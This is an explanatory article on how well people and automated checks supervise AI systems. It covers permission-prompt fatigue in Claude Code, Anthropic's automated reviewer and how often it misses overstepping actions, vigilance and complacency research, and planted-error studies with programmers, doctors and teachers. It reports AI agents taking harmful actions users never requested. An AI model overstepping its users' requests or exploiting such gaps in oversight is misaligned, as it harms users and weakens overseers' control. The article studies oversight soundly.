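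Those people refused far more requests than Claude Code's users do, but they also saw far more that were out of line. Users soon learn to read requests when 7 of 18 are out of line, but not when the assistant oversteps once in 1,000 actions.

Another experiment suggests that many people approve requests because they trust the assistant to request only the data it needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans whether an imaginary assistant could share their data to complete various tasks. Participants approved 89% of requests for data that they correctly thought a task needed, and 78% of requests for data that they wrongly thought it needed. They refused 62.5% of requests for data that they recognized as unnecessary.

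This happened even though the researchers had asked about privacy first and warned participants that the assistant might request too much. Approval fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since each person answered only 20 permission questions. Participants also adjusted to the stakes, choosing "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data.

The researchers used these answers to train software that predicts what a user would allow. It was right 85.1% of the time, so it could spare people many prompts. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Software trained on a tired user's approvals could make the same careless decisions faster.

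### Software takes over the approvals

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check by default. The change applied to new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or employer had chosen a different setting. On 22 October, the company announced that most Claude apps on those plans, which are used by many people who have never written a program, would get the same change the next week.

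Under the new default, called auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. For riskier actions, a second AI model reviews the proposed action and the user's messages, and blocks anything that seems dangerous or goes beyond the request. The second model doesn't see Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to persuade it. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets the prompts back.

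In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, but it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had overstepped. In a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, though the developer Simon Willison points out that it still let 11% of them through.

The evidence from real use is weaker than Anthropic makes it sound. Among sessions from May and June that the company's safety system had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the system flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have produced slightly more harm per session overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups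 may have been doing different work.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, because Claude can then work for longer on bigger tasks, but it is fairly open about the limits. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, though the usage figures suggest that few people do.

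Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that in every mode, its browser assistant must get the user's explicit permission before it enters sensitive information on a website or grants another service access. It isn't allowed to make purchases. Reserving prompts for a few serious actions makes sense, because a user who rarely sees one has more reason to read it.

OpenAI introduced a similar check for Codex in April. In its sample of 10,000 actions, the user would have faced 720 prompts under manual approval but only 3 with the automated reviewer, few enough for anyone to read. But the user now depends on the reviewer, much as a parent depends on ChatGPT's safety notices. If the reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous action, the user won't be asked about it.

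## Why does attention fall when automation is usually right?

Someone who approves 97% of an AI assistant's requests may be careless, or may have learned that nearly all of them are harmless. Long before chatbots, psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in radar operators, pilots and chemical plant staff. They found four reasons why people miss a machine's failures. Attention fades during a long watch. People with other work to do stop checking a machine that always behaves the same way. People need stronger evidence before they report a rare event. And people who only watch a process lose the practice and the current knowledge of it that they need to judge it.

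Fatigue is worth distinguishing from lost skill because a rest may help a tired tutor but not one who has forgotten how to teach fractions. Some of the decline in attention is also a sensible use of time, so telling people to try harder may not change much.

### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were trained and had good reason to care, but according to *Workload Transition*, a book on how crews cope with changes in workload, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

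Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one small step every second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps. The volunteers had to press a key after each double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth.

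This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it had appeared by the second half hour. The volunteers got worse at noticing the signal even though it was no harder to see at the end than at the beginning and they had nothing else to do.

In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential essay on the people who run automated plants, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such experiments that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". That overstates the result of the clock test, in which Mackworth's volunteers still caught 72% of the signals in their last half hour. But an engineer responsible for a chemical plant would understandably find 72% unacceptable.

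### A steady machine and a busy person

Most supervisors have more than one thing to watch. A pilot, for example, monitors the automatic systems while doing other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this situation in two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments more fully.

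Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks to maintain the right levels, while software monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, most of which the software corrected. When it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key.

In every block, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect and instructed them to catch whatever it missed.

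After the fourth block, participants whose software alternated in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with steady software continued to catch few. Average reliability can't explain the difference, because the alternating software caught an average of 11.5 faults out of 16, midway between the two steady versions. The researchers think people quickly form an opinion of a machine that behaves consistently, then stop revising it. They call the resulting poor monitoring complacency.

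At the end, the software stopped working altogether for 20 minutes. People who had used the steady version then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

Whether the steady software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. This suggests that predictability lowered people's guard and the level of reliability didn't matter, but the experiment divided only 24 people among four versions of the task, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The software was also far less reliable than an AI tutor at both levels. Even the better version left the participant two faults to catch every ten minutes. At the error rate published for LearnLM, a human tutor who checked 30 drafts a week would see one factual error roughly every 24 weeks.

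In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the faults very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. So the complacency found in 1993 depends on people having other work as well as on the software's reliability staying constant. This is a different problem from the one Mackworth studied, in which volunteers with no other task got worse over two hours. Parasuraman and colleagues saw complacency in busy people after about 20 minutes.

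### Why people miss rare errors

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost no passenger carries. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner imitated this job in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by having volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten had a tool and 30% when only one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

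Some of these misses happen because searchers have got used to pressing "no" and press it by mistake, and they correct many of them when they can take back their last answer. But the effect also appears in professionals at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during routine screening. When they saw the same cases in a set with far more cancers, they missed 12%.

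Signal detection theory explains why the rarity of errors has this effect even on someone who is paying full attention. A tutor reading an AI's drafts will find some more suspicious than others. Wrong drafts seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct explanations look odd and some wrong ones read well.

The tutor's sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0, the tutor can't tell correct drafts from wrong ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the tutor flags a draft. Flagging a wrong draft is a hit, letting it through is a miss, and flagging a correct draft is a false alarm.

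Put the average suspicion at 0 for correct drafts and 2 for wrong ones, so that d′ is 2, and let both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the evidence, sets the criterion at:

criterion = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)]

Here p is the share of drafts that are wrong. If half are wrong and the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the logarithm is zero and the criterion is 1, halfway between the averages. About 84% of wrong drafts look more suspicious than that. If only 1% are wrong, (1 − p)/p is 99 and the criterion rises to 3.3, which only about 10% of wrong drafts exceed.

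| Drafts that are wrong | Cost of a miss | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 84% | 16% |

The tutor's ability to detect errors is the same in all three rows, and only the criterion changes. In the second row, 1,000 drafts contain 10 errors, and the ideal observer catches one of them. Catching so few is the best policy if every mistake counts the same. Someone who approved all 1,000 drafts unread would make 10 mistakes, and the ideal observer makes about 9.5, so reading the drafts prevents only about half a mistake.

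The detection rate recovers in the third row because a miss is now treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which exactly offsets the rarity of errors. The tutor catches 8 of the 10 errors but also stops to examine 157 correct drafts. A school that wants rare errors caught therefore has to accept many needless interruptions. If managers complain about slow replies and nobody hears about the errors that got through, the tutor has a strong incentive to behave as in the second row.

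Real people don't shift as far as this ideal observer. Wolfe's volunteers still found 70% of the tools at 1% prevalence, though their task may also have been easier. The direction of the shift is well established. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found that rarity made searchers much more reluctant to report a target. Their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true figure is probably lower. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably, so qualified teachers may not be immune.

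Caruso and colleagues also describe a leading account of these searches that adds a second threshold, how long a person will look before giving up. A tutor can miss an error by reading it and dismissing it, or by approving the draft before reaching it.

Attention probably plays a part too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. That explanation may be compatible with a shift in criterion, because people whose minds have wandered will tend to answer "nothing there" by default, which reduces both hits and false alarms.

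The rarity of each kind of error can also matter. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI tutor's mistakes also come in many kinds. A teacher who has seen many arithmetic slips may be ready for the next one but still miss the AI's first misstatement of a question.

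### When a full check costs more than it saves

The signal detection example includes a penalty for false alarms but none for the time a supervisor spends reading. In practice, that time is often the largest burden.

Say that a full check of a document takes 27 minutes and finds any error in it, and that an error which escapes costs someone 10 hours, or 600 minutes. If a share p of the documents contain an error, skipping the check costs 600 × p minutes per document on average. Full checking therefore pays only when

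p > 27/600 = 4.5%

Checking the documents takes 27 minutes. It saves 60 minutes if the AI gets 10% of them wrong, but only 6 if it gets 1% wrong. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes only when the error rate is above 4.5%, or above 9% if the person checking would find only half the errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same numbers and also arrives at 4.5%. The documents were short financial briefs with nine figures each, and checking a figure took three minutes. Lijo assumed these times and wrote them into the instructions of an AI reviewer, so they don't measure anyone's real work. The experiment involved no human reviewers.

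The AI reviewer's checking mostly matched the arithmetic. When Lijo truthfully told it that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. When the rate was 10% or higher, it checked every figure. But when Lijo told it the rate was 3% and it was actually 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

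The threshold is only as reliable as the supervisor's estimate of the error rate, and a good estimate requires checking. Lijo calculates that someone would need to check about 67 documents in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. A teacher who stops reading after ten good replies has much less evidence.

A supervisor can also check only part of a document, which is worthwhile at a much lower error rate. In Lijo's separate model of partial checking, a supervisor takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. Finding it saves 590 minutes, because a missed error takes up 600 minutes and a repair takes 10. A brief check is therefore worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. At an error rate of 2%, a brief check in this model would save time, even though a full check under the first set of assumptions would waste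 it.

The model also implies that a better AI may not mean fewer errors for readers. If the AI gets 8.5% of documents wrong, the best checking time is about 11.5 minutes, and 0.85% of documents go out with an error. If a better AI gets only 1.7% wrong, the best checking time falls to about 3.5 minutes, and 0.85% still go out with an error. The improvement only saves the supervisor time. Readers see fewer errors only once the AI is so good that checking stops altogether. Nobody has tested this prediction on people, and it depends on the assumed chance of finding an error per minute, but it is a good reason not to assume that improving the AI makes its supervised work proportionally safer.

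All this assumes that supervisors consider the full harm of a missed error, but often they don't. If a mistake would lose a pupil ten hours but the tutor only one, the tutor's own threshold for a full check is 27/60, or 45%. Claude Code's users are in a better position because they usually suffer from the mistakes they miss. In the earlier example of permission requests, reading them all is worthwhile only if the dangerous one would lose the user more than the three hours spent reading, which may not be the case for a developer with good backups.

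### Complacent or sensible?

Neville Moray, who spent decades studying how people monitor machines, objected to the word "complacency" because a missed fault doesn't prove that a supervisor was complacent. A supervisor with several things to watch has to divide their attention. How often they should check each one depends on how often it fails and how serious a failure would be, so a reliable machine needs few checks. Even someone who checks exactly as often as they should will miss a fault that comes and goes between checks. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than the best possible strategy required.

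Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). The teacher with 15 minutes to read two hours of chats is a good example, because they would miss most of the AI's mistakes however well they used the time.

The flight simulator experiment is open to this objection. Parasuraman and colleagues counted the faults people missed, which doesn't show how often they looked at the gauges. They had also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, so participants who neglected the gauges were, to some extent, doing as they were told. But people with the changeable software got the same instructions and caught far more faults, without doing significantly worse at the other tasks. It's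 hard to see why the others couldn't have done the same.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered Moray in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accepted that missed faults alone aren't enough to show complacency, and that researchers should compare how much people monitor with how much the task requires. They cited later experiments that did so by recording where people looked or which readings they opened before accepting a computer's diagnosis. Many people checked less than they needed to. They also report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't remove it. The finding about experts fits either view, since experts may also know best how rarely the machine fails.

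*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* partly supports both sides. It calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in such a flight simulation and compares earlier participants' monitoring with it. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify monitoring less. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

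Parasuraman and Manzey seem to be right that people often check too little, even by a fair standard. Moray's point still matters for deciding what to do when a supervisor misses an error and the pupil gets a wrong explanation. If the supervisor checks less than they should, a manager might reasonably ask them to check more. If the supervisor is already dividing their time as well as possible, checking more would only take attention from something else, so the manager has to reduce the workload or stop relying on the supervisor to catch such errors.

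### Losing practice and losing track

A supervisor who looks at the right moment still has to understand what they see. Bainbridge argued that automation gradually takes away this ability. Her essay draws on studies of industrial plants and her knowledge of how their operators think, but reports no new experiment.

Skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for months may have become an inexperienced one. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so those whose skills have faded face a task that requires more skill than usual.

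Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom lessons about the process don't help much unless the operator can practise what they teach. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would never have learned how.

The operator also needs to know what is happening now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information.

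Bainbridge's last point is that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, and then ask the person to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, the person can't follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She was writing about control systems that follow fixed rules, and her description fits some kinds of AI supervision better than others. A maths teacher with enough time can check an AI's explanation of fractions, but a person with no training in programming can't check a command that a coding assistant proposes to run.

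Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

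The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost its record of her path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid needless emergency stops. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

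The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of distraction by the phone.

It also blamed Uber, partly for having no adequate way to deal with its operators' automation complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but it rarely checked the recordings for phone use. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted an emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off while the car was driving itself.

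The case fits the research on complacency well, since the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and usually coped. But one crash can't show how much each mechanism contributed, and a person may look at a phone for many reasons. It does show the risk of relying on a person as the last defence. Uber's engineers could tolerate a one-second pause in the braking because the operator was supposed to be watching. Moray would recognise the problem, because the NTSB found failures by both the operator and the company that had designed the job. Reviewing the recordings might have made the next operator more attentive, but punishing this one wouldn't have done so.

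### From dials to chats

In Mackworth's clock test, the pointer's double jump was over in a second, and a volunteer who missed it could not look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use such fleeting signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A chat transcript stays available too, so a tutor who loses concentration can reread the draft, and a teacher can open the transcript later. We therefore shouldn't expect a teacher's detection rate to follow Mackworth's curve. A developer who watches an assistant's commands scroll past is in a position more like that of Mackworth's volunteers.

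The research on complacency applies better, especially to classrooms. A teacher who is helping one group while 25 other pupils talk to an AI must do a demanding job by hand while monitoring a steady machine, like the people with the joystick. A tutor supervising LearnLM in a single chat is in a situation closer to the second experiment, where people only watched the gauges and did well. With three or four chats open and pupils waiting, the tutor's situation becomes more like the first experiment.

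The rarity of errors affects anyone who has to decide whether something is wrong, but the size of the effect in chats is uncertain. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined all involved searching pictures, and most either told people after each answer whether they were right or gave no feedback. Feedback after every answer made the shift in criterion larger, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A tutor who approves a wrong draft usually doesn't find out, so the shift may be smaller than in many experiments.

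In experiments where people sort items one at a time without feedback, they sometimes broaden their idea of what counts as a target when real targets become rare. A tutor who rarely sees a real error might likewise start correcting harmless phrasing, and so intervene more often without catching more errors.

Errors in a chat are in one respect harder to spot than signals on a dial. Anyone looking at Mackworth's clock could see a double jump, but a fully alert reader can miss a false rule about inequalities if they don't know the maths or don't work through the example. In signal detection theory, this means the reader has lower sensitivity (d′), which is especially a problem when errors are rare. If d′ falls from 2 to 1, an ideal observer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad catches 69% of errors when half the drafts are wrong, and practically none when 1% are. The sensible policy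 is then to approve everything, so having a person review the drafts adds nothing.

A tutor supervising an AI chat has a reason to keep reading besides catching errors, unlike someone monitoring a dial. Tutors who adapt the AI's drafts to the pupil, as LearnLM's tutors did, have to read them even when errors are very rare.

Bainbridge's worry about lost skills applies more to tutors whose whole job is to approve drafts than to classroom teachers, who still explain maths every day and so are unlikely to forget how. Teachers are more likely to lose track of what a particular pupil has been doing, and when they respond to an alert, they have to work that out from the transcript while the pupil waits. The LearnLM trial avoided the risk to tutors' skills by having them write every message themselves in roughly half of their chats. A company that wants each tutor to handle as many pupils as possible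 has a reason to drop those chats, and its newest tutors might then never learn to teach without the AI.

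## Do people catch an AI's errors when they do review its work?

The older research suggests that people will miss many of an AI's errors, but most of it was about dials, radar screens and pictures. Several teams have now planted errors in AI output and counted how many the reviewers caught. In every experiment that reports a rate, the reviewers as a group caught fewer than half. People approving an AI assistant's commands caught the smallest share, 14%.

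Most of the evidence comes from programmers and doctors. No published study appears to have planted errors in an AI tutor's messages to see how many a teacher or tutor would catch.

### Why researchers plant errors

An expert who rereads an AI's messages to count the errors a supervisor missed will miss some too. Planting errors measures the detection rate more directly, because the tester knows in advance how many there are.

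Planting also provides enough errors to count. The tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* flagged five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Suppose someone had reread the approved drafts and found one more. The tutors would then have caught five out of six, or 83%, but with so few errors their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. For larger numbers, the margin of error is roughly:

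margin of error = 2 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

Here h is the detection rate and n is the number of planted errors. With 100 planted errors and a detection rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) reports that curators checked 7,744 blocks of AI-written lesson plans for schools with few resources and rated 96.13% suitable for the classroom. The curators corrected the inaccuracies they noticed, but nobody knows how many errors the plans contained, so there is no way to tell how many they missed.

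Testers choose which errors to plant, so these may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own. Planted errors are also usually far more common than real ones. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so most of these experiments probably overstate how well reviewers would do at work.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text was false.

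Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, which has since replaced most of Claude Code's prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers added little to the automated check, refusing only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Combining their refusals with the check's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

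Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In everyday work, where most requests are presumably harmless, Claude Code's users reject 3% of them. If the testers rejected ordinary requests at a similar rate, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than any other late in a session. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. If people who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, some of the drop is due to who was left rather than a change in their attention.

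Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default in a product it sells. Anthropic also decided which commands were clearly dangerous and doesn't list them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command deleted a file. A developer with months of work at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that tends to make people more careful.

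These objections make the exact figure uncertain but probably don't change the conclusion. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss 59%. Willison wants independent confirmation of other claims in Anthropic's announcement, but he readily accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use, where users had something to lose. Serious harm that users hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and an AI model graded them. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher with manual approval at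 every severity level Anthropic tested.

The gap can't show which mode was safer overall, because Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged sessions in each. The automated check may also have affected which sessions were flagged. If blocking an action made the safety system more likely to flag a session, the flagged sessions in automated mode would include more false alarms, and a smaller share of them would be harmful even if the mode was no safer. The figures also don't show what share of dangerous actions people caught, because Anthropic doesn't say how many the users in manual mode refused.

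### Code that passed its checks

People might do better with a finished piece of work and time to examine it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave that opportunity to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant had an AI write six short functions. Two were correct, two had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment exposing it, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed.

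Participants could read the code, try their own examples and question the AI. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. Even so, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects that had results, or 39%. The paper gives no comparable figure for visible defects, and one wouldn't mean much, since participants couldn't finish a task until its checks passed.

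In one task, the AI wrote code to total a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the error. To catch it, a reviewer had to spot it in the code or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

Most participants did make some extra effort. They relied on the automatic checks alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. The 43 failures break down as follows:

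| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made no check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the AI to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

More than half the failures therefore came from people who did check, but in a way that was unlikely to expose the defect. Telling them to check more often might not have helped much.

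Participants also didn't realise how badly they had done. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally called themselves thorough didn't check more than others, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to pick out the best reviewers.

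Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing, but neither device's data reliably predicted who would catch a defect. Across all participants, eyes settled on fewer points per minute when people succeeded, but the pattern reversed among the 16 with mixed results. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of that difference must be the time the repair took.

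Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them their results, and they fixed 51% in the last three. One participant who had failed a task without knowing it concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. Practice may also have helped. People probably do worse than 51% in ordinary work, where nobody has just told them about the errors they missed.

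A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

### Doctors who sent the draft

A doctor who checks an AI's reply to a patient before sending it has almost the same job as a tutor supervising LearnLM. Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors on this task in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor reviewed 18 drafts addressed to fictitious patients, four of which contained a serious error. The errors were a typo in the name of a medicine, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency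 treated as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four errors on average, and only one doctor addressed them all. Only five noticed the diabetic emergency, which could have killed the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A tutor supervising LearnLM could similarly improve the tone of a message but overlook a wrong number in it.

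Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. But 18 messages is a fairly short session, and more than one in five contained an error. It seems at least as likely that the doctors trusted the drafts from the start. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% safe to use.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises Qazi and colleagues' randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each doctor worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were free of errors for one group, but the researchers had inserted significant mistakes into the other group's.

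The doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the mistakes don't seem to have deterred many doctors from using it. The trial measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not the share of mistakes they noticed. All the doctors had taken the course, which may have helped somewhat but clearly didn't stop the mistakes from affecting their reasoning.

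Radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also often missed errors in advice they believed came from a new AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, and the suggested rating was always correct for the first 10. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would not have seen how much they differed when it was wrong.

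### The closest test of teachers

The closest study to a planted-error test of teachers used an AI that grades teaching videos. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos without help on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

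The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They were better at catching excessive praise (51%) than excessive criticism (40%). They also caught bigger errors more often, disagreeing with 55% of the scores that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

This is one of the better results in this area, and the conditions were favourable. The reviewers had already formed their own view of each video, and the researchers had told them to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them. More than a quarter of the scores had been altered. If only 1% of the scores were wrong and the reviewers behaved the same way, then for every 1,000 scores they would object to about 4 of the 10 wrong ones and to 99 correct ones. They would probably soon object less often and so miss more of the errors.

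The study provides little evidence about false explanations, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. But one video already contained a false explanation, which placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. In the round without AI help, all 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI detected the mistake. This is a single example, and a biology teacher might well have caught the mistake, but we would expect similar misses when a teacher supervises an AI tutor outside their own subject.

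A tutoring company could run the missing experiment fairly easily. LearnLM's 17 tutors reviewed about 213 drafts each over seven weeks. Replacing six of each tutor's drafts with false explanations would have produced about 100 planted errors. The platform would have to stop any approved error before it reached the pupil, just as Anthropic's testers could approve a dangerous command without running it. The planted errors would make up around 3% of drafts, so they would still be more common than LearnLM's own errors appear to be, but much rarer than those in the experiments with doctors and radiologists.

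### A better AI, but no better decisions

An experiment with recruiters is often cited as evidence that using a more accurate AI to make up for the errors reviewers miss can backfire. For his 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on the applicants' maths ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers and didn't need to plant any errors.

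Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and knew roughly how accurate theirs were. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent around 30 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about 19 seconds, slightly less than recruiters without AI.

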